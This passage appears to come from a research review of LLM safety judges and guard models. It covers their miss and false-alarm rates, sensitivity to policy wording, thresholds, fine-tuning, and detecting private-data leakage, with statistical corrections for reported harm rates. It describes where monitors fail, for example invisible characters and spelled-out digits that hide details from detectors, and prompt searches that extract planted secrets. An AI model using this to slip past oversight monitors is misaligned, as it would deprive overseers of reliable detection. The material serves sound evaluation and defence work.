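Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort prompts into classes "1" and "2". The judges then followed the definitions more than twice as often, though still not always. Neutral labels are easy to try when a judge doesn't seem to be applying a policy.

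Any rewrite can also have unintended effects. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Weng, Feng and Xie tested whether verdicts depend on a policy's meaning or on its wording. Their four main judges were low-cost models that read records of AI agents' actions. Three people checked that each rewrite intended to be equivalent kept the policy's meaning. Because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, the researchers first measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate from the rate of changes after a rewrite.

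| Judge | Changes with an identical prompt | Extra changes, sentences restructured | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 35.0% |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its usual variation. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Rewrites that kept the same meaning caused no extra changes in the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model.

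These figures measure how unstable the verdicts are, not how often the judge misses harm, and a changed verdict is sometimes an improvement. In one case, the judge called an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe until the researchers moved the rubric's exceptions. But a miss rate measured with one version of a rubric may not hold after an editor tidies the rubric, so the team should measure the rate again.

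The judges in the last column changed many verdicts when the policy changed, which seems to contradict Alloula and colleagues, whose judges resisted altered definitions. Strictness alone can't explain the difference, because one of those definitions was simply a stricter version of the original. But it made even neutral information unsafe, and Alloula and colleagues attribute the resistance to a conflict with what the judges had learned about safety. Weng and colleagues changed how serious a violation had to be, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", and half the cases in the pool they drew on were ambiguous. Judges may follow a new policy more readily in such cases. A judge that does follow a stricter policy should miss less harm, but it will also flag more harmless outputs.

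### Showing the judge the whole conversation

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests how adding earlier messages affects a detector of attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A conversation counts as flagged if the detector flags any turn. Given only the current user message, the detector missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 51% of harmless ones. Given all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and flagged 22%.

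The percentages are consistent with a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If so, misses fell only from 9 to 6, which could be chance, while false alarms fell from 42 to 18. Including the earlier messages mainly made innocent ones easier to recognise. That could reduce misses indirectly, because a team with fewer false alarms can lower its threshold for flagging harm.

Judging one exchange at a time sometimes gives a similar overall result to judging whole conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each chatbot reply with only the preceding user message, and the average of these scores closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. But this could happen even if the judge misread the few replies whose meaning depended on earlier turns. The researchers acknowledge that their method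 can't show how context changes the reading of a reply. Rescoring every reply with its full history would show this, but it would require many more long and expensive calls to the judge.

### Lowering the threshold

If a judge returns a score, lowering the threshold is the simplest way to reduce misses. The usual threshold of 0.5 is often too high. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that the guards ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) had their best F1 scores at about 0.1. The default can fail badly on unfamiliar material. On one benchmark of AI agents' behaviour in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught less than 1% of the harm, although everything it flagged was harmful. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark improved every guard tested, but they all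 still scored at least 15 points below a detector that uses a model's internal activity.

A lower threshold helps only if harmful items score higher than harmless ones, and subtly harmful items may not. Karne and Balaji reset their guards' thresholds using harmless robot instructions. When the guards flagged 1% to 3% of harmless instructions, the robot still completed the task without a flag in 50% to 90% of the runs with implied harm. Bringing that rate below 50% for most of the guards required flagging about 10% of harmless instructions. If 1 instruction in 100 were harmful, a guard would then raise about 990 false alarms in every 10,000 instructions and catch perhaps 50 of the 100 harmful ones.

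Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, reports a similar limit for chat requests. Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, four guards let through, on average, more than a third of the harmful requests in the hardest group. Combining two guards did little better than lowering the threshold of the best one. The best pair cut misses in this group of 344 requests from 153 to 108 but raised more false alarms. With its threshold lowered to match the pair's false-alarm rate, the best single guard missed 116.

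Some judges have no useful threshold to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that reasons before its verdict with one that returns only a label. Almost all (99.8%) of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Adding worked examples

A prompt can include a few labelled cases for the judge to imitate, a method called few-shot prompting. *UDHRBench* tested this with two acceptable answers and two human-rights violations. With these examples, the most lenient judge, the 27-billion-parameter Fanar, caught more violations, but its false alarms tripled from 16 to 48. Grok 4.1 Fast became more lenient, with false alarms falling from 153 to 135 and its miss rate rising from 21% to 23.5%. *UDHRBench* concludes that examples mainly change how strict a judge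 is, without making it better at telling violations from acceptable answers.

The choice of examples matters too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tests a judge on answers to questions about videos and reports that the verdicts shown in the examples bias the judge's own verdicts, more in one direction than the other. A team that adds examples should therefore try several sets with different mixes of "safe" and "harmful" verdicts, and measure misses and false alarms for each.

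### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has reduced misses the most. In Liao and colleagues' companion-chat test, it cut the miss rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard from 77% to 26% but also increased false alarms.

The Keemans fine-tuned Gemma 4 26B, the only open model in their test that had both returned readable verdicts and used the low end of the scale. It has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. They trained it to reproduce a weighted average of the three commercial judges' scores, and set the weights for each metric after comparing the judges with one psychologist. For empathy, for example, Claude's score counted for 60% because it was closest to the psychologist's.

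Failures made up only about 17% of the training data, so a model could do fairly well by giving high scores to everything. The usual remedy is failure-oversampling, which repeats the failures so the model sees them more often. When the Keemans included every failure three times, the overall scores became worse than the original model's. Most failures involved advice or boundaries, so tripling them made boundary failures appear in 36% of the training examples instead of 17%. The model learned to give low scores for advice and boundaries indiscriminately. In the final version, aipsy-judge-1.0, the Keemans repeated only the rarer failures that involved neither advice nor boundaries.

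| Agreement with the weighted average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a crisis (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 49% |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Crisis handling | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The last four rows give the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores. The fine-tuned judge caught 92% of crises but became slightly worse on boundaries and advice. The crisis flag records whether the user is in crisis, not whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. The judge still missed about half of the harmful or inadequate replies, catching 49%.

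The Keemans argue that few of these misses were dangerous. Of the 335 missed failures, 34 involved crisis handling, which they describe as about 5% of all 652 failures. But the miss rate for crisis handling could be much higher than 5%, because it is 34 divided by the number of crisis-handling failures alone.

The reference scores are also weak. A single psychologist, who had helped design the test, rated 173 of the replies used in the comparison, and he rated only about 11 of them on crisis handling. The Keemans kept stricter scores than his on advice and boundaries, where they considered him too lenient. The table therefore measures agreement with scores that he influenced rather than with his own ratings. It also covers all 3,000 replies, apparently including the training examples, so the judge may do worse on new conversations.

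A model trained to copy other judges also learns the errors they share. The psychologist gave the reply to the user in danger of self-harm a 0 for empathy, while even the best commercial judge gave it a 4. No weighting of the commercial judges' scores could have taught the new judge to give a 0. That would require training on human labels of such replies, which the Keemans leave to later work.

Karne's experiment shows that the choice of harmless training examples also matters. Karne fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to flag harmful requests, whether the harmful aim was stated or implied. On requests that the model it protects would have answered, recall rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests with the same range of phrasing reduced these false alarms, and the final version had a recall of 89%. When the added requests came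 instead from a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety and lost its gains on other benchmarks.

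## How does detecting leakage differ from detecting explicit harm?

A person can usually recognise explicit harm from the output alone. Instructions for forging a bank statement are harmful whoever reads them. But the sentence "Ana earns £62,400" is a leak only if the company keeps salaries private and the reader isn't entitled to know, so it isn't a leak if Ana is asking about her own pay. To detect leakage, a judge therefore needs information about what was secret, who will read the output and what those readers already know.

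*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) specifies much of this for each of its tests, in which AI agents work together on office tasks such as booking a patient's follow-up appointment. Each test lists the private details involved, typically 29, and the ones the task requires, typically 3. Two specialists, such as healthcare compliance officers or auditors, rated every detail, and a detail counted as required only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The permissions also vary by destination, so an agent may be allowed to pass a detail to another agent but not to save it in a file.

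### The forms a leak can take

The same secret can get out in several ways, and each demands something different from the detector.

| Form | Example | What it takes to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "Ana earns £62,400." | A search for the number |
| Encoded | "Ana earns six-two-four-zero-zero." | Decoding, then a search |
| Partial | "Ana's salary has five digits and starts with 62." | A rule for how much counts as a leak |
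| Paraphrased | "Ana is on a little over sixty-two thousand." | Understanding the sentence |
| Inferred | "Ana earns exactly twice what Ben does." | Knowing that the reader knows Ben's salary |

A search for exact strings rarely raises a false alarm, but it finds only leaks that repeat the private text exactly. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 excerpts from their agents' messages and outputs. Searching for unique marker strings they had planted among the private details found 8% of the leaks. Adding software that recognises names and standard formats, such as social security and credit card numbers, raised this to 18%. A small LLM judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, found 93% by itself, with a false-alarm rate of 6%.

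About 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases or similar. For example, an agent would write that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code, or that an account held over $50,000 instead of giving the balance. String searches therefore scored low partly because of the test material, and would do much better on a system that leaked mostly account numbers.

The 93% needs some caution because the paper doesn't identify who labelled the 1,000 excerpts. It also reports the same error rates, 7.4% for misses and 4.8% for false alarms, for this set and two smaller ones. Those rates are impossible for one of the smaller sets, which had 100 leaks and 100 harmless excerpts and could only produce whole percentages. The large gap between string searches and the judge is probably real, but the judge's exact miss rate is uncertain. A domain expert also reviewed 100 leaks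 that the system had detected and confirmed 94, but this measures precision, not how many leaks the system missed.

Simple disguises can defeat a detector that does well on ordinary text. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested this on software that replaces private details with placeholders before a text reaches an AI agent. Inserting invisible characters hid 99.7% of the details that a rule-based detector had previously caught. The same trick hid less than 1% from a detector trained on examples, but spelling out digits as words hid 28% of numerical details from it. These detectors are not LLM judges, but if a team used one to select which texts a judge reviews, the judge would not see the leaks that the detector missed.

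A reply can refuse a request and still leak the secret. Suppose a user asks for a door code and the assistant replies, "I'm not allowed to tell you that the code is K7R2." A judge that looks for refusals may clear this reply, while a string search would catch it. But if the user had typed the code first, the string search would still flag the reply, even though it would disclose nothing new. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in any test that reads only the output, and addresses it by excluding prompts that contain the secret.

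### Judges that don't know the secret

A secret-aware judge receives the protected information along with the output. A secret-blind judge has to recognise a leak without it.

Feng and Stiller show the difficulties a secret-blind detector faces. They taught language models made-up 16-character codes, each linked to a named project, and trained the models to refuse to reveal them. Because the researchers had planted the codes, a program could check for leaks without human labels. It removed spaces and punctuation and searched for the complete code. It also decoded and searched text written in base64, a common way of representing data as letters and digits.

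Among 26,854 outputs, the program found 6,426 leaks. A detector that didn't know the real code then flagged every output containing 16 characters in a row that could have been a code. This rule was guaranteed to catch every leak, but it also flagged 4,974 outputs that contained the wrong characters, so only 56% of its flags were correct. If a model invents a plausible code, even a very capable judge can't distinguish the output from a leak without knowing the real code.

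The researchers also tried two LLM judges without giving them the codes. Llama-Guard-3-8B gave its usual verdict on whether the exchange was safe, and "unsafe" counted as a leak. This tests for leaks only indirectly, because a reply that reveals a project code may not break any rule in a general safety policy. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, which is just above the size limit for a small judge, a more suitable question, which was whether the response revealed or encoded the requested code. It received only the first 1,000 characters of each response. Unreadable verdicts from either judge counted as "no leak".

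Feng and Stiller compare the number of leaks each judge reported with the number the program found. That comparison can't give a miss rate, because misses and false alarms cancel out in the totals. A judge that missed half the leaks and raised one false alarm for each leak it missed would report the right total.

The Qwen2.5 judge in *AgentLeak* was also secret-blind. The researchers kept the private details out of its prompt so that the evaluation wouldn't create more copies of them. This is sensible for real data, but the judge can then recognise only text that looks private, and can't check whether a diagnosis is the patient's real one. Its results may therefore depend on how often the agents make details up. In live use, a company may have to use a secret-blind judge, since it is unlikely to have a complete list of its secrets.

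Knowing the secret should help an LLM judge detect leakage, but none of these studies tests this by giving a judge the same outputs with and without the secret. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Remembering More, Risking More*, where a large judge that could read the agents' memories missed very few violations. Two smaller judges that also knew the secret did much worse.

### A secret-aware judge that saw leaks everywhere

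Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether removing names, numbers and other identifying details from a text also removes the private facts. A redacted text might still reveal that someone has lost their job, even without naming them. They showed a judge the redacted text and one private fact, and asked whether a reader would still learn the fact or confidently infer it. The judge, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, gave 3,564 verdicts across six versions of the texts, one of them unredacted.

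One of the researchers then answered the same question for 102 of these items, 17 from each version, without seeing the judge's answer or knowing how the text had been redacted. The judge classified the fact as something a reader could infer in 81% of cases, and the researcher did so in 58%. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.09).

Using the judge's answers instead of the person's would have changed the study's conclusion. The judge's answers indicated that redaction made little difference, but the person found that a reader could infer the fact from all 17 unredacted texts and from only 24% to 53% of the texts redacted by four of the methods. A simpler automatic measure, which counted how many of the fact's important words remained, also indicated that most facts survived, but it too matched the person's answers poorly (kappa 0.25). Without human labels, the researchers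 could have taken the agreement between these two inaccurate measures as evidence that most facts survived redaction.

A second person, who was not an author, rated all 102 items independently and agreed with the first on 87% of them, so the question was reasonably clear to people. Three other models also answered the question, with the same prompt and texts. The paper reports agreement instead of error counts, but the counts can be calculated from the published rates and kappas. The table treats the first person's answers as correct.

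| Rater | Facts called inferable | Missed, of 59 | Miss rate | 95% interval | False alarms, of 43 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 15 | 44 | 75% | 62–84% | 0 (0%) | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 83 | 9 | 15% | 8–27% | 33 (77%) | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 88 | 5 | 8% | 4–18% | 34 (79%) | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 38 | 24 | 41% | 29–53% | 3 (7%) | 0.49 |
| Second person | 58 | 7 | 12% | 6–23% | 6 (14%) | 0.74 |

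The 27-billion-parameter judge missed about as many leaks as the second person did, but it also flagged 77% of the facts that the first person considered safe. The 32-billion-parameter model also erred by flagging safe facts. The smallest and largest models erred by missing leaks, so leak judges can err in either direction.

Kappa would again be a bad guide for a team that wants to catch leaks. The 8-billion-parameter model has a higher kappa than the 27-billion-parameter model but misses five times as many leaks. The largest model has by far the best kappa but misses 41% of leaks. The two middle models are not a safer choice either, because they flag more than 80% of the facts.

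The prompt may explain some of the false alarms, because a judge that has just been shown the secret may find hints of it where a reader who doesn't know the secret would see nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter model was shown the same secrets and raised almost no false alarms. All four models were also compressed to about 4 bits, which may have affected some more than others. With 17 items for each version of the texts, the study is too small to show which kinds of redaction caused the most errors.

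### A secret-aware judge that missed most leaks

Ma and colleagues also checked the judge that other researchers had supplied with PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an AI agent completes a task, such as writing a message, while holding private information it shouldn't reveal. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, decides whether the agent's final action revealed each private item. Ma's team drew 120 of its 5,508 verdicts, and two people who weren't authors answered the same question without seeing the judge's answers.

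The two people agreed on 115 of the 120 cases (kappa 0.92), which is closer agreement than researchers usually get on subtle harm. Readers who know the secret and can see the output can often tell clearly whether it leaked. All five disputed cases involved text that software had rewritten or partly masked, where it was harder to say what still counted as disclosure. The judge agreed with each person only about 75% of the time, and it contradicted both people in 27 of the 115 cases they agreed on.

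This 75% makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it is. The researchers selected cases partly by the judge's verdict, so that "leak" would be well represented. The published figures fit a sample with 60 cases of each verdict and about 15 errors among each 60. But over the whole benchmark, the judge called only 18.9% of items leaks. Weighting the two halves to match gives the following estimate:

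- Correctly flagged leaks are 75% of the 18.9%, or about 14% of all items.
- Missed leaks are 25% of the other 81.1%, or about 20% of all items.
- The miss rate is therefore 20/(14 + 20), or about 59%.

The exact split of the errors is uncertain, and with only 60 cleared cases the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, this judge probably misses about half of the leaks or more, even though it was told what to look for. The unweighted miss rate from the 120 cases would have been about 25%.

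The question in this test was easier than the one about redacted texts. The judge had to decide whether an action revealed an item, which people found almost unambiguous. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model missed more than the 27-billion-parameter model did on the harder question. The two tests used different models and prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference in misses is due to the question.

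### When "leakage" means something else

Some published leakage rates measure how often a chatbot uses irrelevant information, not how often it reveals a secret. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. It uses "cross-domain leakage" for answers that bring in an irrelevant memory, as when a chatbot lets a user's school experiences influence its answer to a medical question. The user already knows the fact, and nobody else sees it. The judge has to decide whether the memory was relevant, which is closer to assessing answer quality than to detecting a disclosure.

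To check the judge, six people compared answers from eight models. Their ranking closely matched the judge's, with a correlation of about 0.9 in absolute value. This supports using the judge to compare models, but the ranking can't be used to measure how often the judge misses failures, because it would stay the same if the judge missed half of every model's failures.

The scoring rule also makes a judge's individual errors harder to see. Each model answers a question three times, and a single bad answer counts as a failure. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers would wrongly fail a model on about 14% of the questions where all three answers were good. The rule also hides misses, because the judge has three chances to catch a model that gives a bad answer every time.

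### The same models on explicit harm and leakage

The ideal comparison would give one judge a mix of harmful and leaking outputs, with human labels for both. The evidence here is indirect, but two models appear in both the leakage and the explicit-harm results.

| Model | Explicit harm | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Missed 83% in Gao's test | Missed about 7% in *AgentLeak* |
| Mistral, 7B | Missed 1.6% in the *SARSteer* audit, after fine-tuning | Missed about 59% in the PrivacyLens check, without that fine-tuning |

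The first row suggests that leakage is much easier to detect than explicit harm, and the second suggests that it is much harder. Differences in judge setup could explain both results. Gao asked Qwen2.5 an untuned yes-or-no question, while El Yagoubi and colleagues used 200 labelled excerpts to choose a threshold for its scores. The *SARSteer* audit used a Mistral model trained on human labels for almost exactly the audit's task, while the PrivacyLens check used a general chat model with a prompt.

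Neither row shows what would happen if the setup stayed the same. A team therefore can't use a judge's miss rate on explicit harm to predict its miss rate on leaks, or the reverse, and needs separate human labels for each.

Detecting leakage also requires facts about the specific setting. Better training might help a judge recognise more kinds of harmful instructions, but training on general examples can't teach it a particular company's salaries or which employees may see them. Unless someone supplies these facts with the output, the judge will catch only what looks private to an outsider.

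### Leaks that the judge never sees

A judge can't detect a leak in text it isn't given. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that gave the user a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. In 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs they examined, the final output was clean but a private detail had passed between the agents or into their shared memory.

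The paper reports that an audit of final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the 2,076 runs the audit would miss divided by all runs, including those with no leak. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so the audit would miss about 61% of them. The miss rates in the first section are corrected in the same way.

These figures depend on a strict definition. Any detail that the task didn't require counts as leaked as soon as one agent passes it to another, even if no outsider sees it. A company that trusts its agents and secures its records may not regard this as harm. The leak counts also come from the automatic detectors, so they include the detectors' errors.

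An audit can also fail because none of its prompts makes the system leak. Feng and Stiller measured these failures separately from the judge's errors. They wrote 4,096 prompts about each planted code by combining eight ways of framing the request with eight requests, eight answer formats and eight kinds of pressure. For each of 48 pairings of a code with a trained model, they tried every prompt about that code and checked the outputs with the program that had access to the code. In 30 of the 48 pairings, at least one prompt produced a leak.

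The researchers then calculated that an audit using 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would on average have found no leak in 41% of the 30 leaking combinations. The program makes no errors under its own definition of a leak, so all of these misses would occur because the sample included no prompt that produced a leak. Most came from 13 combinations in which seven or fewer prompts produced one. If only one of the 4,096 prompts produces a leak, an audit needs to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

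If 256 prompts drawn at random from the 4,096 produce no leak, as many as 46 of the 4,096 could still produce one, at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 48. This is reassuring if users choose prompts at random, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

One method of choosing prompts favoured features that had already produced leaks. With 256 prompts per combination, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. But it found no leaks in 43% of the leaking combinations, no better than random selection, because it had no information to guide its choices until it found a first leak.

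In a separate experiment, an automated search rewrote its prompts based on how much of the code each reply contained. On average, it had missed 82% of the codes after 16 prompts and 51% after 256. Thirty combinations of code and model appeared in both experiments. The search failed on 15 of these, but 10 of those 15 leaked in the other experiment, which tried all 4,096 prompts.

Even with the full set of prompts, a clean result applies only to the exact way the team ran the model. Running the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed 342 of the verdicts. One combination produced a single leak when the prompts ran in groups and none when they ran one at a time.

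An audit can miss a leaking system because the search doesn't trigger a leak or because the judge doesn't catch it. If the search triggers one leak in 59% of the systems that can leak, and the judge catches 85% of those leaks, the audit will expose only about half of the leaking systems. More prompts will improve the first figure but not the second, so a team needs to know which is the bigger problem. The team can find out by planting secret codes, because a program can then check every output for the complete code and show which leaks the judge missed.

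Planted secrets have limits as a reference. Feng and Stiller count a leak only when the whole 16-character code appears, directly or in base64, so a reply that gives 15 of the characters or spells the code backwards counts as safe. The reference is exact for random codes, but it would be much less useful for a fact such as a diagnosis, which a model can express in many ways.

### Leaks that no single output reveals

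Some leaks exist only in a combination of outputs. For example, an assistant might tell one person that the average salary in a team of five is £50,000. After Ana leaves, it says the remaining four average £46,900. Anyone who sees both replies can work out that Ana earned £62,400. An annotator reading either reply alone would rightly label it safe, so collecting more labels of single outputs can't reveal the problem.

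Another way to detect leakage is to test whether someone can recover the secret. Ma and colleagues did this for single texts. They removed the most sensitive value from each private fact, such as a name or an amount, and gave a model the redacted text and four possible values of the same kind. Because they knew the right answer, they could score the results without a judge or an annotator.

The best detector left the value visible in only 15% of the texts. In the rest, a 32-billion-parameter model still picked the correct value from four options 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did about as well. The test is easier than a real attack, since an attacker seldom has a list of options. Some questions may also contain clues, so a fairer baseline would be the score of a model that sees the question and options without the text.

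A similar test can cover a whole series of outputs. Suppose a team runs its assistant 100 times, each time randomly giving Ana one of two salaries. An observer (a person or a model) reads all the outputs from each run and guesses the salary. If the outputs contain no information about the salary, the observer should be right in about 50 runs. If it is right in 65, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 55% to 74%, which is good evidence of a leak.

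If the observer guesses at random whenever it finds no clue, 65 correct answers imply that it worked out the salary in about 30 runs and guessed in the other 70. The team can then give the same outputs to its judge, first one at a time and then all together. If the judge flags nothing when it reads them one at a time, it has missed the leak in all 30 or so runs, even though each of its verdicts may match what a careful person would say. A score near 50 would be less informative, because another observer might notice a pattern that this one overlooked.

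## How does the miss rate change a reported harm rate, and does it carry over to new data?

Researchers often report a model's harm rate as the share of its outputs that a judge flagged. Misses lower this figure and false alarms raise it, and the two rarely cancel out. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compares three Qwen2.5 judges with human labels on 194 responses. People labelled 15% of the responses dangerous, while the judges, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, flagged between 32% and 55%. The two smaller judges also ranked the tested models in an order that correlated only weakly with the human ranking (0.26).

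Judges can also understate an increase in harm. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measures how many more harmful replies a 3-billion-parameter model gives after compression. In one test, the increase was 6.2 percentage points based on a 14-billion-parameter judge's labels, 11.0 based on Llama Guard's and 19.4 based on human labels. The human figure is rough because it uses 25 labelled pairs of replies to represent 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm.

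### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge's flags include the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. If *f* is the flagged rate and *h* is the true harm rate, then

*f* = recall × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*).

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In Gao's test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a recall of 17.4% and a specificity of about 99.1%. If the same judge flagged 2% of new outputs, the corrected harm rate would be 0.011/0.165, or 6.7%, more than three times the flagged rate.

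That estimate depends heavily on the specificity. Gao's figures imply only 3 false alarms among 326 harmless responses, so the true specificity could be anywhere from 97.3% to 99.7%. The table shows how the corrected rate changes across that range, for Gao's judge and for a hypothetical one that catches 90% of harm.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate, recall 17.4% | Corrected rate, recall 90% |
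|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 98.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 98.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 98.0%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags. Any lower specificity gives a negative harm rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for these data. The weak judge's estimate moves much further because the formula divides by recall + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). With a J of 0.165, an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the estimated harm rate by about six points.

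If J is zero, the reported rate can't be corrected. The check on the food-ordering agent passed all 220 conversations, so its recall was 0%, its specificity was 100% and the formula becomes 0/0. A check like this gives the same rate whether 1% or 50% of conversations are bad. The team can learn the true rate only from human labels.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the misses. Precision also depends on how common harm is. Gao's judge had 94% precision on a set where 45% of responses were harmful, but in the 2% example above it would have about 58%. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of actions were unsafe, but only 25% if 1% were.

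### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A corrected rate has sampling error from the judged outputs and from the labelled outputs that supplied the recall and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine them in one standard error:

√( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *h*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ ) / (*R* + *S* − 1),

where *R* is recall, *S* is specificity, *n* is the number of judged outputs, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that people labelled. They also make small adjustments for samples with few errors.

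If Gao's judge flagged 2% of 10,000 outputs, an ordinary 95% interval for the flagged rate would run from 1.7% to 2.3%. Lee and colleagues' corrected interval for the harm rate would run from 0% to about 12%. Judging a million outputs would barely narrow the corrected interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set. In their simulations of an imperfect judge, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one contained it about 95% of the time.

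More than 90% of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity, even though the judge's main fault is missing harm. Most outputs are harmless, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects a lot of them. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when the number of harmless labels per harmful label is about

(1/*f* − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate).

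If a judge flags 20% of outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 4%, the best split for estimating the harm rate is two harmless outputs for each harmful one. It is not the best split for estimating the miss rate.

The correction may not be worth making, because a team could use the same number of human labels on a random sample of the new outputs and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to help when half the outputs are harmful, and about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough.

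### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It measures the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on a labelled sample, then adjusts the judge's rate on the large set by that difference. It is closely related to Kim's two-stage design.

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 1,000 drawn at random from the same source and find 45 harmful, or 4.5%. The judge flags 32 of those 1,000, or 3.2%, which is 1.3 percentage points too low. Only 26 of the 32 are harmful, so it raises 6 false alarms and misses 19 harms. Adding 1.3 points to the 3.0% from the large set gives an estimate of 4.3%.

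A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. The estimate is

human rate + *λ* × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled sample).

The labelled sample had slightly more flags than the large set (3.2% against 3.0%), so it probably also had slightly more harm, and the formula lowers the human rate a little. The best *λ* is the judge's precision minus its false omission rate, multiplied by the share of all outputs that only the judge has read. In the example, *λ* is about 0.72, which gives an estimated harm rate of 4.4%. If the judge's flags carry no information, its precision equals its false omission rate, so *λ* is zero and the estimate equals the human rate.

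| Method | Estimated harm rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flagged rate, uncorrected | 3.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.5% | ±1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.2% | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered | 4.3% | ±1.0 point |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 4.4% | ±1.0 point |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but all the better estimates fall outside it. Rogan–Gladen does worse than the human labels alone because it uses the 1,000 labels only to estimate recall and specificity. It doesn't use the 4.5% harm rate found in a random sample.

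*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering is general. When the labelled outputs are a random sample of the data, prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method is more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes used as labels, the 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

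*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to make better use of a small labelled set by keeping the judge's estimated error rates within a plausible range. This constraint can bias the result slightly but makes it vary less. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and combining it with grouping outputs by the judge's confidence cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

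### Comparing two models

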